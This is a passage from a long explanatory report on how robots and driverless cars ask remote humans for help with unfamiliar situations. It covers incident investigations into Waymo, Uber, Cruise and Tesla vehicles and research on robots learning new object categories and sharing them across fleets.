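About half of Waymo's agents work in the Philippines. They need a Philippine driving licence and receive training in local road rules, but Markey's office argues that anyone who influences a car on American roads should generally hold a US licence. A licence is easy to check, but it is weak evidence of how well someone interprets an unusual scene through a camera. The agent who gave the wrong answer in Austin was in the United States, so moving every agent to the country would not eliminate this kind of error.

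Companies try to keep helpers accurate in different ways. Waymo tests agents on each type of request, trains them with recordings of real events and requires them to recertify every six months. An agent who makes a mistake loses certification immediately and must retrain. May Mobility gives its agents ten minutes' rest for every 75 minutes worked and turns badly handled sessions into training simulations. Aurora's specialists work 12-hour shifts, with breaks away from their desks. The companies do not report how these arrangements affect the number of wrong answers.

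Waymo measures how often its agents are correct and how long they take to handle requests, but does not publish the results. In 2025 it had TÜV SÜD, a certification organisation, audit the programme, and says the audit confirmed that its practices follow industry guidance on remote assistance. An audit of procedures is useful evidence that training takes place, but it does not provide the error rate needed to decide whether a robot should ask a human or stop. In the care-home example, that rate had to be below 8%.

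Senator Markey has asked the federal road safety regulator to investigate these practices, and his office has announced planned legislation that would include reporting requirements (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026).

### Tractors that stop first

John Deere's self-driving tractor stops before anyone reviews its images. A tractor in an empty field can usually afford this, whereas a taxi in traffic often cannot. Vision Systems Design's *John Deere Introduces Autonomous Tractor* describes the procedure for the 8R model, whose stereo cameras look in every direction:

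1. If the system finds an unknown object within a safety zone around the tractor, the tractor stops and sends images to the cloud.
2. Several people review the images independently.
3. If they all agree that it was a false alarm, they restart the tractor. This takes about 23 seconds, by the company's account.
4. If there may be a real obstacle, the farmer gets an alert.

John Deere says that software on its newer system, which has sixteen cameras, takes about 100 milliseconds to sort the images and decide whether the area is safe to drive over. The software does not need to identify the obstacle. As in the comparison with an empty table described earlier, it needs a good model of normal ground instead of a complete list of things that might lie on it. It could still miss an object that looks like soil or stubble, and then no reviewer would see that object.

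Requiring two reviewers to agree is also safer than relying on one, because the tractor stays still when they disagree, so one careful reviewer can prevent a restart. If each reviewer wrongly dismissed 5% of real obstacles, and their errors were independent, both would dismiss the same obstacle only 0.25% of the time. Their errors are probably correlated, though, because they look at the same pictures and may both miss a fence wire.

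This caution slows the work. *Deere Uses Images for Autonomous Tech* (Miller, 2023) reports that the tractors sometimes stopped for birds, because the company had not expected to see so many. At 23 seconds each, a hundred such stops in a day would take about 38 minutes, in addition to the reviewers' time. In these accounts, Deere does not give the number of stops per hour or the share that were false alarms, so we cannot tell from the 23-second figure whether the arrangement saves labour overall.

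### Warehouses, pavements and homes

Warehouse robots can also wait for help fairly safely, because a difficult parcel can stay in its bin. Plus One Robotics, which makes software for picking robots, has a remote worker look at an image and show the robot which item to grip. The company has claimed that one worker can support as many as 50 robots, but without the number of requests per thousand picks, this figure does not show how often the robots fail to handle an item alone.

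Some pavement delivery robots have relied on people almost continuously. The San Francisco Chronicle reported in 2019 that workers in Colombia sent Kiwibot's robots in Berkeley new directions every five to ten seconds, and that each worker could handle up to three robots. The workers were planning the route, so most of their instructions were part of normal operation rather than answers to a robot's questions. These figures are too old to describe current delivery robots, but they show why a customer cannot tell how much a robot does by itself just by watching it.

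Home robots need help with a much wider range of tasks. When 1X began taking orders for its humanoid robot NEO in October 2025, the company offered to have a remote operator guide the robot through chores it could not yet do. In remote operation, a person controls the robot's movements instead of advising its software. This could work well for an inhaler, because the operator can recognise it and move it carefully. The robot does not need to notice that the inhaler is unfamiliar, as long as the operator is already in control when it reaches the table.

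The operator also sees the room through the robot's cameras. The Wall Street Journal reported at the launch that owners would have to approve a connection and could make areas off limits to the robot, and that software could blur people in the picture. Blurring would protect some of a resident's privacy, but the pharmacy label on her inhaler could still show her name and treatment.

### What reviewers see and what happens to the pictures

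The best-known leak of images from a household robot involved pictures collected for training rather than for live assistance. In December 2022, MIT Technology Review reported that it had obtained 15 screenshots of images recorded by iRobot vacuum cleaners in 2020, including one of a woman on a toilet. iRobot had sent images to Scale AI, which pays people to label data, and contract workers in Venezuela had posted some of them in private online groups.

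iRobot said that the pictures came from special development models, not from vacuum cleaners that it sold to customers, and that the people who used them had agreed in writing to data collection. These are important qualifications, because the leak does not show that ordinary customers' pictures were exposed. But the people in the pictures had little control over what happened once contractors could see them. Live assistance creates the same risk whenever a reviewer can copy an image, even if the robot asked for a good reason.

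Vehicle companies restrict access in several ways. Motional's agents can use only the outside cameras and sensors, and Waymo bans personal electronic devices from the rooms where its agents work. May Mobility says it does not keep the raw data streamed to an agent after the session ends. However, it records its agents' screens during their shifts for training and improvement, and those recordings may preserve some of the same pictures.

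Outdoor pictures can be sensitive too. Cummings worries about remote staff abroad viewing live footage of Washington. Waymo replies that a car can refuse unsafe guidance, which addresses the danger of someone misdirecting it but not the question of who can watch its cameras.

In a care home, it would probably be safest for the robot to ask a nurse on the premises, who may already be allowed to see the resident's room and medicines. If the robot must ask someone outside the home, it could crop the picture to the object and hide any text. The reviewer would then learn less about the resident, but would also lose the label and surroundings that make an inhaler easy to identify. The schematic drawings that Schneider and colleagues tested would reveal even less, but they might not show that an unfamiliar object is medicine.

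## What incident investigations found

Operators of driverless cars do not publish how often their remote staff make mistakes, so most public evidence of failure comes from accident investigations and recalls. These show failures at nearly every step of dealing safely with something unfamiliar. Some cars did not recognise a hazard, and others asked for help but got a wrong or delayed answer. Several stopped correctly but then drove on.

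Some of these documents are more independent than others. Koopman's *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* describes the NTSB as a neutral investigator whose recommendations are not binding. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, can open investigations that lead to recalls. A recall of driverless taxis usually means that the company updates the software on its own fleet. The company also writes the recall report, so the cause given is its own account rather than an outside finding.

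### A pedestrian whose label kept changing

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test vehicle running Uber's experimental driving software hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, aged 49, as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The official account is the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

The system detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before the impact but kept changing its label for her. Planetizen's *Uber's Self-Driving Cars Couldn’t Detect People Outside of Crosswalks* lists the labels in order: vehicle, other, vehicle, other, bicycle, other, bicycle. The changes mattered because, according to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* on the crash, the software used an object's label to estimate its likely path and intention. *Blind Spot*, DeepLearning.AI's summary of the case, reports that the software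 also restarted its tracking each time the label changed.

Suppose a pedestrian walks towards a car's lane at 1.4 metres per second. The car's software can calculate her speed from two positions recorded a second apart. If she is 5 metres from the lane at the second reading, the software can predict that she will reach it in about three and a half seconds. If the software then changes its label for her and starts tracking again, it has only one position. It cannot calculate a speed from that, so it may treat her as standing still.

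This is close to what happened in Tempe. About 1.5 seconds before the impact, Herzberg was partly in the car's lane, and the software classified her as a stationary object and planned to steer round her. By 1.2 seconds before the impact, it had classified her as a bicycle moving into the car's path. WNYC's *Feds Say Self-Driving Uber SUV Did Not Recognize Jaywalking Pedestrian* reports that by then it was too late to brake safely. The software could not classify her as a pedestrian because its design did not account for people crossing away from a crosswalk, according to NTSB findings quoted by Streetsblog USA (2019).

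Uber's software could classify an object as "other" when it fitted none of the main categories, and it classified the pedestrian that way three times. The car still did not brake or steer away in time. An "unknown" label only helps if the planner responds to it cautiously. The software could also have kept tracking her position however it classified her, since a car needs to avoid a moving object of that size whether or not it can identify it.

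Uber had a human in the driver's seat to catch such mistakes, but she was watching a video on a mobile device. Fortune (2019) reports that the company had cut back to one safety driver per car less than five months earlier. People are bad at watching for rare errors, as the baggage-screening experiments showed. Uber later told the NTSB that its revised software would have identified Herzberg and started braking more than four seconds before the impact. This claim, which is Uber's own, suggests that the sensors had collected enough information and that the software misused it.

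Other recalls involved less dramatic recognition problems. KTVU's *Waymo recalls more than 1,200 self-driving cars after minor crashes* (2025) describes 16 collisions with gates, chains and similar obstacles between 2022 and 2024, none of which caused injuries. NHTSA said several of the incidents it was investigating involved "clearly visible objects that a competent driver would be expected to avoid". An earlier recall of 444 vehicles followed two minor collisions in Arizona and concerned software that could wrongly predict how a towed vehicle would move. The towed vehicle was an ordinary one, but it was not moving as vehicles usually do.

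### Cars that stopped correctly and then drove on

In Atlanta on 22 September 2025, a Waymo car came out of a side street beside a school bus that was letting children off. The car stopped, then drove round the front of the bus, near the children, and along its other side, past the extended stop arm. NHTSA opened an investigation the following month based on a media report, according to its *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025).

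Waymo gave its explanation in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The company designs its cars to keep out of the way of priority vehicles, including school buses. A software release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. Some cars that had stopped or slowed for a school bus then calculated that they might be blocking it or another priority vehicle, and drove on to clear the way. Waymo installed a correction between 5 and 17 November and recalled 3,067 vehicles in December. It knew of 12 citations and no collisions related to the fault.

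The cars had responded to the bus, but a rule with a sensible purpose overrode their decision to wait, so better recognition would not have prevented the failure. A care-home robot could fail in the same way if it correctly decided to leave an inhaler alone but also had a rule to clear every table before lunch. Its developers would need to make sure the rule could not override that decision.

Waymo's recall over manual traffic control, filed in November 2026, concerns another car that stopped but set off again too soon. Tiền Phong's *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn*, a Vietnamese newspaper report on the filing, describes the collision that led to it. In May 2026, a police officer was directing traffic by hand at a junction, and a Waymo car correctly obeyed the signal to stop. Crossing traffic then hid the officer from the car. When the junction ahead cleared, the car set off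 without permission and collided with a vehicle that emerged from behind the obstruction. Waymo found that the software did not reliably retain an officer's command once the officer was out of sight. The company completed an update on 6 November.

The Tempe software lost an object's past movement when the object's label changed, and the Waymo software lost an instruction when its source disappeared from view. Both faults could affect a robot that abstains. If it decides not to touch an inhaler, it needs to keep that decision after its arm briefly blocks the camera.

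### The wrong answer in Austin

The school bus case that involved a human answer happened after Waymo had installed its correction. The NTSB gives this sequence for the morning of 12 January 2026, in daylight and clear weather:

1. A westbound school bus stops to pick up students, with its red lights flashing and two stop arms extended.
2. An empty Waymo car coming the other way is the first vehicle to stop for it.
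3. Three passenger vehicles pass the bus in the lane next to it.
4. The Waymo car asks a remote agent, "is this a school bus with active signals?"
5. Another passenger vehicle passes, this time on the Waymo car's side of the road.
6. The agent answers "No".
7. The Waymo car drives past the bus with the stop arms still out, and the car behind it does the same.

There was no crash, but in this case asking led the Waymo car to commit a traffic violation. It had stopped safely and was behaving correctly until it received the answer. *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (Shepardson, 2026) reports that the car asked because other vehicles were passing. The NTSB gives the order of events but not the reason for the question. It also does not say what the agent could see, how long they took, or whether the passing traffic influenced them.

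It was reasonable for the car to ask instead of simply waiting, because a parked bus with its lights off could stay where it is all day. But a wrong "No" sends the car past children who may be crossing, while a wrong "Yes" only delays an empty car. Suppose that passing the bus wrongly is 100 times as bad as waiting for it to leave. Even if asking has no drawbacks of its own, it is better than waiting only if the agent gives a wrong "No" less than 1% of the time.

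Waymo could allow for this by requiring a second agent to confirm any answer that would let a stopped car move again, much as John Deere's reviewers must agree before a tractor restarts. The car could also wait a minute and look again before asking, since a bus loading children will usually leave. Both measures would slow the cars, and the NTSB has not yet said whether it will recommend either.

The NTSB's findings on Austin are preliminary, and it has not determined a probable cause. Koopman expected the final report to take 12 to 24 months, so early 2027 at the earliest. He also pointed out that companies and regulators often respond late or inadequately to NTSB recommendations on automated vehicles.

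### Whether the school bus correction worked

By early December 2025, there were signs that the correction was incomplete. CBS News' *Waymo recalls more than 3,000 vehicles over faulty software* reports that Austin's school district knew of 20 illegal passes that school year and had issued a citation for one of them after Waymo said the fault was fixed. The district asked Waymo to stop driving around schools at pick-up and drop-off times, but the company refused, according to Shepardson. NHTSA also wrote to ask whether Waymo had stopped driving around schools at those times or planned to.

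In November 2026, NHTSA opened another inquiry, covering 2,895 vehicles, into whether the correction had worked. Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents under review happened after Waymo had finished installing it. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March. The lack of citations is encouraging, but schools were on holiday for part of that period, and a citation depends on someone recording the violation.

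The incident of 12 January also shows why a software update may not be enough. Waymo's correction stopped its cars from prioritising the progress of other vehicles over waiting for a bus. It would not prevent a car from driving on after an agent gave it wrong information. The two failures look the same from the street, so a count of illegal passes cannot show which part of the system needs fixing.

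### Too many questions at once

A helper can also fail by answering too late, as the backlog of requests during San Francisco's power cut showed. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* (2026) describes Waymo's cars as shutting down, whereas the company says that answers were delayed. The two descriptions are compatible, because a car waiting for an answer looks much like a broken one to the drivers behind it.

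Testing cars one at a time would not reveal this problem, because an agent would be free to answer each car promptly. CBS News also reports that Waymo vehicles disrupted traffic during the city's Fourth of July fireworks in 2026, but gives no cause.

### When the fallback causes harm

If nobody can answer in time, a vehicle is supposed to reach a minimal risk condition, the stable stopped state described earlier, but it must first judge its situation correctly. In October 2023 in San Francisco, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi also hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. According to Cruise's recall report the following month, the software had misclassified the collision as a side impact, so the robotaxi tried to move out of traffic when it should have stayed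 still.

Pulling over is often safer than stopping in a traffic lane, but it was the wrong response here because a person was under the car and the software had not recognised this. A fallback that involves movement can therefore fail for the same reason as the action it replaces. The table robot has a similar problem if it tries to put a glass down safely on a spot where it has not noticed the inhaler.

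A fallback can also be too weak. Waymo recalled cars that, after detecting a flooded lane they might not be able to drive through, "may slow but not stop" on faster roads, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). Slowing down can give the car time for a better look at the water, but it does not help if the car then drives into it. Waymo also paused its service in Georgia and Texas in May 2026 because cars were entering flooded streets.

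A stop that is safe for passengers can still harm other people, as when Waymo vehicles held up an ambulance during the power cut. The earlier expected-loss calculation assigned stopping a fixed loss of 12, but the actual loss depends on who is waiting behind the vehicle. A car that has stopped because it is uncertain may not detect that an ambulance needs to get past.

### Two crashes under remote control

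Some companies let remote operators drive the car as well as answer questions. Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis* (2026), citing TechCrunch's analysis of NHTSA data, describes two crashes in Austin while remote operators were driving Tesla robotaxis. Both cars had a safety monitor behind the wheel and no passengers.

In July 2025, a car's safety monitor asked for help. A remote operator took over, sped up, drove up the kerb and hit a metal fence. In January 2026, an operator took control and hit a temporary barricade at a construction site at about 9 mph.

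Delayed video could matter in a tight space, but the published descriptions do not show whether transmission delay contributed to either crash. Calculating a failure rate would also require the number of times that operators took control. The two crashes do show that a person who takes over can make ordinary driving errors, which the car's software may not prevent. Tesla's speed limit for remote driving probably reduces the damage from such errors more than it reduces their number.

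### Freeway closures that the cars drove into

The most serious regulatory action of 2026 concerned cars that drove into roadworks at speed, going past the closure signs or between the traffic cones. Waymo often illustrates remote assistance with a car that asks which lane the cones have closed. The first three rows of this table come from NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), and the last two from Tiền Phong's account of the recall filed in November.

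| Date in 2026 | Waymo cars | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| 11 April | 1 | Passed ramp closure signs into planned roadworks in Phoenix |
| 19 April | 5 | Did the same in Phoenix |
| 18 May | 7 | Drove between cones into lanes with active construction in the San Francisco Bay Area |
| 1 October to 6 November | 8 | Entered lanes closed by cones, patrol cars or construction vehicles |
| 9 November | 3 | Entered construction areas marked by cones |

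Waymo reported no collisions in the autumn cases or the Bay Area freeway encounters. Passengers could still face frightening situations. CBS News quotes Elliot Slade, who was riding with his fiancée in May when their car drove through a construction zone and police chased it. He had seen the construction signs and the lights, and he says the car sped up.

According to the first recall report, which covers 3,871 vehicles, the cars failed to recognise the construction zone "and/or" gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards. Better detection would address the first problem, but a car that recognises a closure and enters it anyway to avoid another hazard needs different priorities. Waymo did not say how many of the 13 cars had each problem.

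The report does not mention a car asking a remote agent a question in any of the 13 cases. Waymo's remedy included making cars slow down when they detect that they may be in a construction zone, and allowing more remote assistance once they have entered one. Slowing down before the zone is confirmed is a sensible improvement. But an agent who can help only after the car has entered the zone cannot prevent the entry. Neither measure works if the car does not detect a possible construction zone.

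Waymo resumed freeway driving on 25 June, but the problem returned in the autumn. On 5 November, three cars entered a closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, a car on Interstate 280 in San Francisco tried to pass police vehicles that were holding back traffic. In *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, Hogan explains that patrol cars in such a "traffic break" zigzag slowly across the lanes with their lights on to clear a stretch of road. He was confused when he first encountered one, but he slowed down and stayed behind the police.

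His account is a good example of how to handle something unfamiliar. He did not need to know the manoeuvre's name or rules to see from the flashing lights and swerving police cars that the ordinary rules might not apply. Staying behind was safe under nearly any explanation. The car could probably recognise a patrol vehicle, but a detector that looks only for unknown objects would miss an unfamiliar situation in which every object is familiar.

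On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles banned Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, citing "an imminent hazard to public safety" (Kelety, 2026, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*). Waymo then suspended freeway rides in its other markets. It filed the two November recalls on the 19th, while it was still working on a permanent remedy for closed lanes (The Straits Times, 2026, *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*). Tiền Phong reports that 4,488 vehicles were affected and that all of them had received an interim remedy by 11 November.

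If the three cars at Burlingame are among the eight in the table's fourth row, 18 of the 24 entries happened on just four days. Cars with the same software are likely to make the same mistake at the same closure, whereas one human driver's misreading of a sign is little evidence about the next driver. A fleet operator could therefore treat the first error as a warning and keep other cars away, provided that somebody notices it quickly. On 6 November, Waymo narrowed where its cars could drive, but three more entered closed lanes three days later.

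### Why no failure rate follows from these cases

Investigators hear only about cases that went wrong, and only some of those. Recall reports do not include the times a car stopped for a school bus, asked an agent, was told "Yes" and waited. Koopman notes that most of the school bus reports came from Austin because its buses carry enforcement cameras, while reports from Atlanta depended on observers witnessing a violation. The higher count in Austin, 20 known cases against Atlanta's six, therefore does not show that the cars behaved worse there.

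In Tempe, too, the public learned about earlier problems only after a death. IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* reports that Uber's test vehicles had been in 37 other crashes and incidents in autonomous mode over about 18 months. Most were minor, but one car had hit a bollard in a bicycle lane. Arizona state authorities told the NTSB that they had collected no safety information from the companies.

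Dividing incidents by miles is of limited help. Waymo's cars were covering about two million miles a week in October 2025, and the 12 citations in its first school bus recall fell within about seven weeks, or roughly one per 1.2 million miles. But most of those miles involved no school bus. Twelve violations would be 1.2% of encounters if the cars met 1,000 buses with their stop arms out, but 0.012% if they met 100,000. Koopman estimates, in what he calls a back-of-the-envelope analysis, that the cars' record at school buses was perhaps ten times worse than that of human drivers.

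Fleet statistics are much more favourable. According to Waymo's own figures, reported in Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (2026), its vehicles have 95% fewer serious crashes and 82% fewer injury-causing crashes than human-driven vehicles. The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) found in federal data that Waymo's crash rate per million miles was falling, even though its accidents in Los Angeles had tripled in a year as the fleet grew. The rate is more informative than raw totals. Land Line's *California to Waymo* (2026) counts Waymo vehicles in 536 of the 572 autonomous vehicle crashes reported in California in 2026, but Waymo has by far the largest fleet, and the count does not account for mileage or fault.

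The safety statistics can be accurate despite these incidents because crash rates count only collisions, and Waymo reported none from the school bus fault or the autumn lane closures. A low crash rate is also weak evidence of how well asking a human works. When a nine-year-old girl ran out from behind a double-parked vehicle in Santa Monica in January 2026, a Waymo car hit her, but the company says the car had first braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph. If that account is right, automatic braking slowed the car, since a remote agent could not have answered a question in that time.

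A good record can also stop applying when the software changes. Waymo's cars had passed 100 million miles by July 2025, but the company traced the school bus fault to a release from August, so none of those miles could have revealed it. A care home that relied on a robot's past record would face the same problem after each update, unless the developers tested again with unfamiliar objects.

Driverless car companies must report crashes to NHTSA. But if a care-home robot puts a resident's inhaler in the bin, there is no crash to report, and the staff may not find out until the resident needs it.

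## Learning new objects and sharing them across robots

Once a nurse has told the care-home robot that the object beside the cup is an inhaler, neither that robot nor robots in other homes should have to ask about the next inhaler. Researchers have built robots that learn a new category from an answer like this. They have also shown that fleets of robots can improve by pooling what they learn, but most of that evidence concerns movement skills, such as packing a box, rather than the names of objects. Sharing names risks spreading one wrong answer to every robot in the fleet.

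### From one answer to a category

The nurse supplies only a word. The robot also needs examples of what inhalers look like, and it has to learn from them without losing its ability to recognise cups and bottles. Mancini, Karaoguz and colleagues (2019), in *Knowledge is Never Enough*, describe an early system that does this on a robot. A neural network turns each picture into a list of numbers, and the system represents a category by the average list for its pictures. It then works as follows:

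1. The robot compares a new object with the average for each category. The closer the match, the higher the score. If no score exceeds a threshold, the object is unknown.
2. The robot submits a picture of the unknown object to Google's image search, which returns a keyword. A person corrects the keyword if it is wrong.
3. The robot uses the keyword to download pictures of the new category from the web.
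4. The system trains the network on these pictures and adds an average for the new category.

The averages change as more pictures arrive. If the robot has seen 30 pictures of inhalers and gets 10 more, the old average counts for three quarters of the new one and the 10 new pictures for one quarter.

Training on new pictures can make the network forget old categories. As it adapts to inhalers, it may start to produce different numbers for cups, which then no longer match the stored average. To prevent this, Mancini and colleagues' system keeps 2,000 old pictures, choosing those closest to each category's average, and mixes them into the new training. It also penalises the network when its numbers for a picture differ from those the previous version produced. Without this penalty, accuracy fell significantly, but too strong a penalty made the network bad at learning new categories. Because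 the memory is fixed at 2,000 pictures, the system can keep 100 per category when there are 20 categories, but only 20 per category when there are 100.

The system's accuracy depended heavily on which pictures it learned from. In a test with 50 unknown categories, its accuracy was on average 9% higher than that of an older method whose network did not change, but only 3.5% higher when it learned from web pictures instead of the test's own training pictures. The improvement was also modest on pictures taken from the viewpoint of someone handling the objects, which Mancini and colleagues attribute to how different web pictures look. They also ran the system on a two-armed robot, which correctly flagged a red hammer as unknown and learned it, but they present this as an illustration and give no success rate.

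The source of the pictures also determines the effect of a wrong answer. Suppose the nurse calls the inhaler a perfume bottle. If the robot downloads pictures of perfume bottles, it may still find the inhaler unfamiliar and ask again. If it attaches her label to its own pictures of the inhaler, it will confidently identify the next inhaler as a perfume bottle.

A robot can sometimes name an unfamiliar object without asking anyone. Young, Kunze and colleagues (2017), in *Semantic web-mining and deep vision for lifelong object discovery*, combined an image classifier with knowledge of which things usually occur together. In an office kitchen, the classifier rated a microwave 0.47 for "safe", 0.34 for "crate" and 0.27 for "microwave". The software rejected the first two because they were not closely related to the kettle, mug and fridge nearby. From some angles it chose "dishwasher", but combining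 the votes from several views gave "microwave". Context could be unhelpful for an inhaler on a dining table, because the plates and cups around it would make tableware seem a more likely answer.

The robot can also make its own training pictures. In ter Kuile's *Handling the unknown* (2021), a depth camera scans the new object, and software turns the scan into a 3D model and renders pictures of it. The classifier compares each object with stored examples, so adding a category does not require retraining. For a teapot, the rendered pictures worked about as well as photographs, and the system also recognised other teapots. This result is encouraging but covers only one kind of object.

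With a newer open-vocabulary detector, adding the word "inhaler" to the list may be enough if the model already connects the word with the right images. This is much less work than collecting pictures, but it will not help with a device released after the model was trained. Miller and colleagues also found that longer lists made such classifiers less accurate.

### What robots can send one another

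#### Descriptions in a common database

RoboEarth, a European research project of the early 2010s, aimed to give robots a shared online database of objects, places and tasks. KnowRob, a system developed at the University of Bremen, provides a structured way to store and reason with such knowledge. A vision program can describe a cup as an orange cylinder of type "cup", while a program that controls an arm can describe the same cup by its handle and the position in which a gripper should hold it.

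A considerable advantage of an entry like this is that people can read and correct it. However, the receiving robot still has to connect the description to what its own camera sees. If it classifies the object as a bottle, the word "inhaler" and the note to leave it alone are useless.

#### Pictures for central retraining

Robots can send their pictures and labels to a central computer, which trains one model on all the examples and sends it back to the fleet. However, the pictures may show residents' rooms and take up a lot of bandwidth. *Robot Fleet Learning via Policy Merging* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) puts the traffic at terabytes a day for pooled data, compared with megabytes for trained models. The new model may also do worse than the old one at some tasks, and every robot that installs it gets the same fault, as happened with the software release behind Waymo's school bus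 recall.

#### Merged models

Each robot can instead train its own copy of the model and send only the weights, the numbers that determine how the network behaves. Simply averaging the weights often fails, because two networks can do the same calculation with their internal parts arranged in a different order.

Suppose a network separates bottles from bowls by calculating height minus width. In robot A's copy, unit 1 measures height, unit 2 measures width, and the output is unit 1 minus unit 2. In robot B's copy, unit 1 measures width, unit 2 measures height, and the output is unit 2 minus unit 1. Both robots give identical answers. If we average their weights, each unit measures half the height plus half the width, and the output weights of +1 and −1 average to zero, so the merged network outputs zero for every object.

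Wang and colleagues' method, Fleet-Merge, reorders the units in each network so that they correspond, then averages the networks. In their tests it outperformed other merging methods by more than 50%. With repeated merging during training, a single network learned 50 simulated manipulation tasks without any robot sharing its data. Training on pooled data still set the upper limit on performance.

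#### Federated learning

Federated learning repeats this exchange many times. The robots train on their own data and send model updates to a central computer, which combines them and returns a new model for the next round. The survey *AI-IoT-Robotics Integration* (2026) describes this as attractive where privacy, bandwidth or boundaries between organisations rule out pooling data.

Federated learning works less well when the robots see different things. *ForgeVLA* (2026) explains that their updates then drift apart, which makes the shared model harder to train, and that the problem is especially acute for robots because their bodies, tasks and surroundings vary so much. In *FeDepth*, a study of how robots estimate distance from images, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) describe severe losses of performance under such differences. Their method was consistently more robust than standard federated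 learning.

New categories make this harder. If one robot in 1,000 learns about inhalers and the others change nothing, a plain average keeps only a thousandth of what it learned. The robots must also agree on what each output means. If one robot uses its seventh output for "inhaler" and another uses it for "hearing aid", averaging will mix up the two.

#### Add-on modules

In shared-experience lifelong learning, robots can keep a common model fixed and exchange small modules that add to it. For example, one robot can train a module on inhalers and send only that module to the others. They can install it without changing how they recognise cups, and remove it if it turns out to be wrong.

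Each robot must still choose the right module for the object in front of it, which is another recognition problem. The module also works only with the model it was built for. A stored average like those of Mancini and colleagues would be even smaller to send, but it would no longer represent the object once the receiving robot retrained its network.

### Experiments with fleets

Research on robot fleets has concentrated on movement. *Fleet-DAgger* (Hoque, Chen and colleagues, 2022) studied how to divide a few human helpers among many robots that all learn from them. It simulated 100 robots with 10 supervisors, which were trained programs rather than people. The best rule helped stuck robots first, then uncertain ones, then those at risk of getting stuck. Early in training, however, it left stuck robots idle so the supervisors could spend their time teaching.

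This rule achieved up to 8.8 times the alternatives' return on human effort, which is roughly the number of successful tasks per unit of supervisors' time. Its advantage was small in a test with four physical arms and two remote people. Hoque and colleagues suggest this was because people chose freely between equally good movements, so a robot could be uncertain without needing help.

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Task Interactive Robot Fleet Learning with Visual World Models*, tested Sirius-Fleet, a system that predicts what the robot's cameras are about to see. It alerts a person if the prediction resembles earlier failures or looks unfamiliar. People supervised the robots throughout the first of three rounds, and only when alerted in the other two. The robots' success rate without help rose by 13% in simulation and 45% on physical arms, and with help it exceeded 95% in both.

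Sirius-Fleet also becomes less sensitive to unfamiliar scenes on tasks where the robot needs little help. This saves people's time but could be a poor policy for rare objects. For example, if a robot had cleared hundreds of tables successfully, its monitor would be least sensitive when the first inhaler appeared.

The largest of these experiments with physical robots is *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026), in which up to 96 two-armed robots shared one movement model. A person marked each attempt as a success or failure and then reset the scene. When an attempt failed, the software took up to three seconds of recording from just before the end and searched the fleet's successful attempts for similar moments. It then trained the model more heavily on what the successful robots had done.

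Success at packing a phone and its accessories into a box rose from 79.2% to 98.3%, measured on two robots of the same model that had supplied no training data. With 16 robots in the fleet, success reached only 86.7%, and with eight it fell below the starting level. When the 16-robot fleet trained without the search for similar moments, success was 64.2%. Pooling experience can therefore make robots perform worse if there is too little of it or the training uses it poorly.

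| Experiment | Robots | Human effort | Gain | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoque and colleagues, simulation | 100 | One simulated supervisor per 10 robots | Up to 8.8 times the return on effort | Other ways of assigning helpers |
| Hoque and colleagues, physical | 4 arms | One person per 2 robots | Small | Other ways of assigning helpers |
| Liu and colleagues, physical | Arms of one model | Full supervision in round one, then on request | Success without help up 45% | Their own starting model |
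| Wang and colleagues, simulation | 5 separate datasets by default | No extra help during merging | Over 50% | Other ways of merging |
| *Learning from Fleet Experience*, phone packing | 96 | One label and one reset per attempt | 79.2% to 98.3% | Their own starting model |

None of the gains in the table is measured against robots that learned alone. The closest comparison is another result from *Learning from Fleet Experience*, in which the fleet's success rate averaged 12.3 percentage points higher across five tasks than that of a single robot learning by trial and error with human corrections. The two used different learning methods, though, so sharing may not explain the whole difference. Larger fleets also collected more data in total, because each robot practised for the same length of time.

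The human effort was also substantial. Packing a phone takes two to three minutes, so 96 robots working without a pause would need roughly 1,900 to 2,900 labels and resets an hour. Labelling and resetting require less skill than steering a robot, but a care home could not supply that much labour.

Movement skills are easier to share than categories in one important respect, because a person can usually see whether a movement succeeded, such as putting a phone in a box. Category mistakes can be harder to spot. A cleared table looks like a success even if the robot put an inhaler in the bin, and if a person marked it as a success, the whole fleet would learn to copy the mistake.

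### One wrong label in a fleet

Suppose a nurse tells one robot that an inhaler is a perfume bottle, and the robot's software sends this label to a fleet of 1,000 robots. If each robot sees an inhaler twice a day, the fleet makes 2,000 wrong identifications daily.

Sharing answers does not necessarily increase the average number of mistakes. If a fleet asked nurses 2,000 questions a day and they answered 5% wrongly, the robots would make an average of 100 mistakes a day. If the robots shared one nurse's answer instead, there would be a 5% chance of 2,000 mistakes a day, which also averages 100. But a shared mistake affects every robot at once and lasts until somebody notices it, because the robots have stopped asking.

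Sharing also saves enough questions that the operator can have each answer checked. If three people name the object independently and the majority decides, the chance of a wrong label falls from 5% to about 0.7%, and the average number of mistakes falls to about 15 a day. This works only if most people know the object. If 60% of people would make the same mistake, a majority of three is wrong 65% of the time. An operator could require all three to agree and have the robots leave the object alone if the answers differ.

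#### Tracing and withdrawing a label

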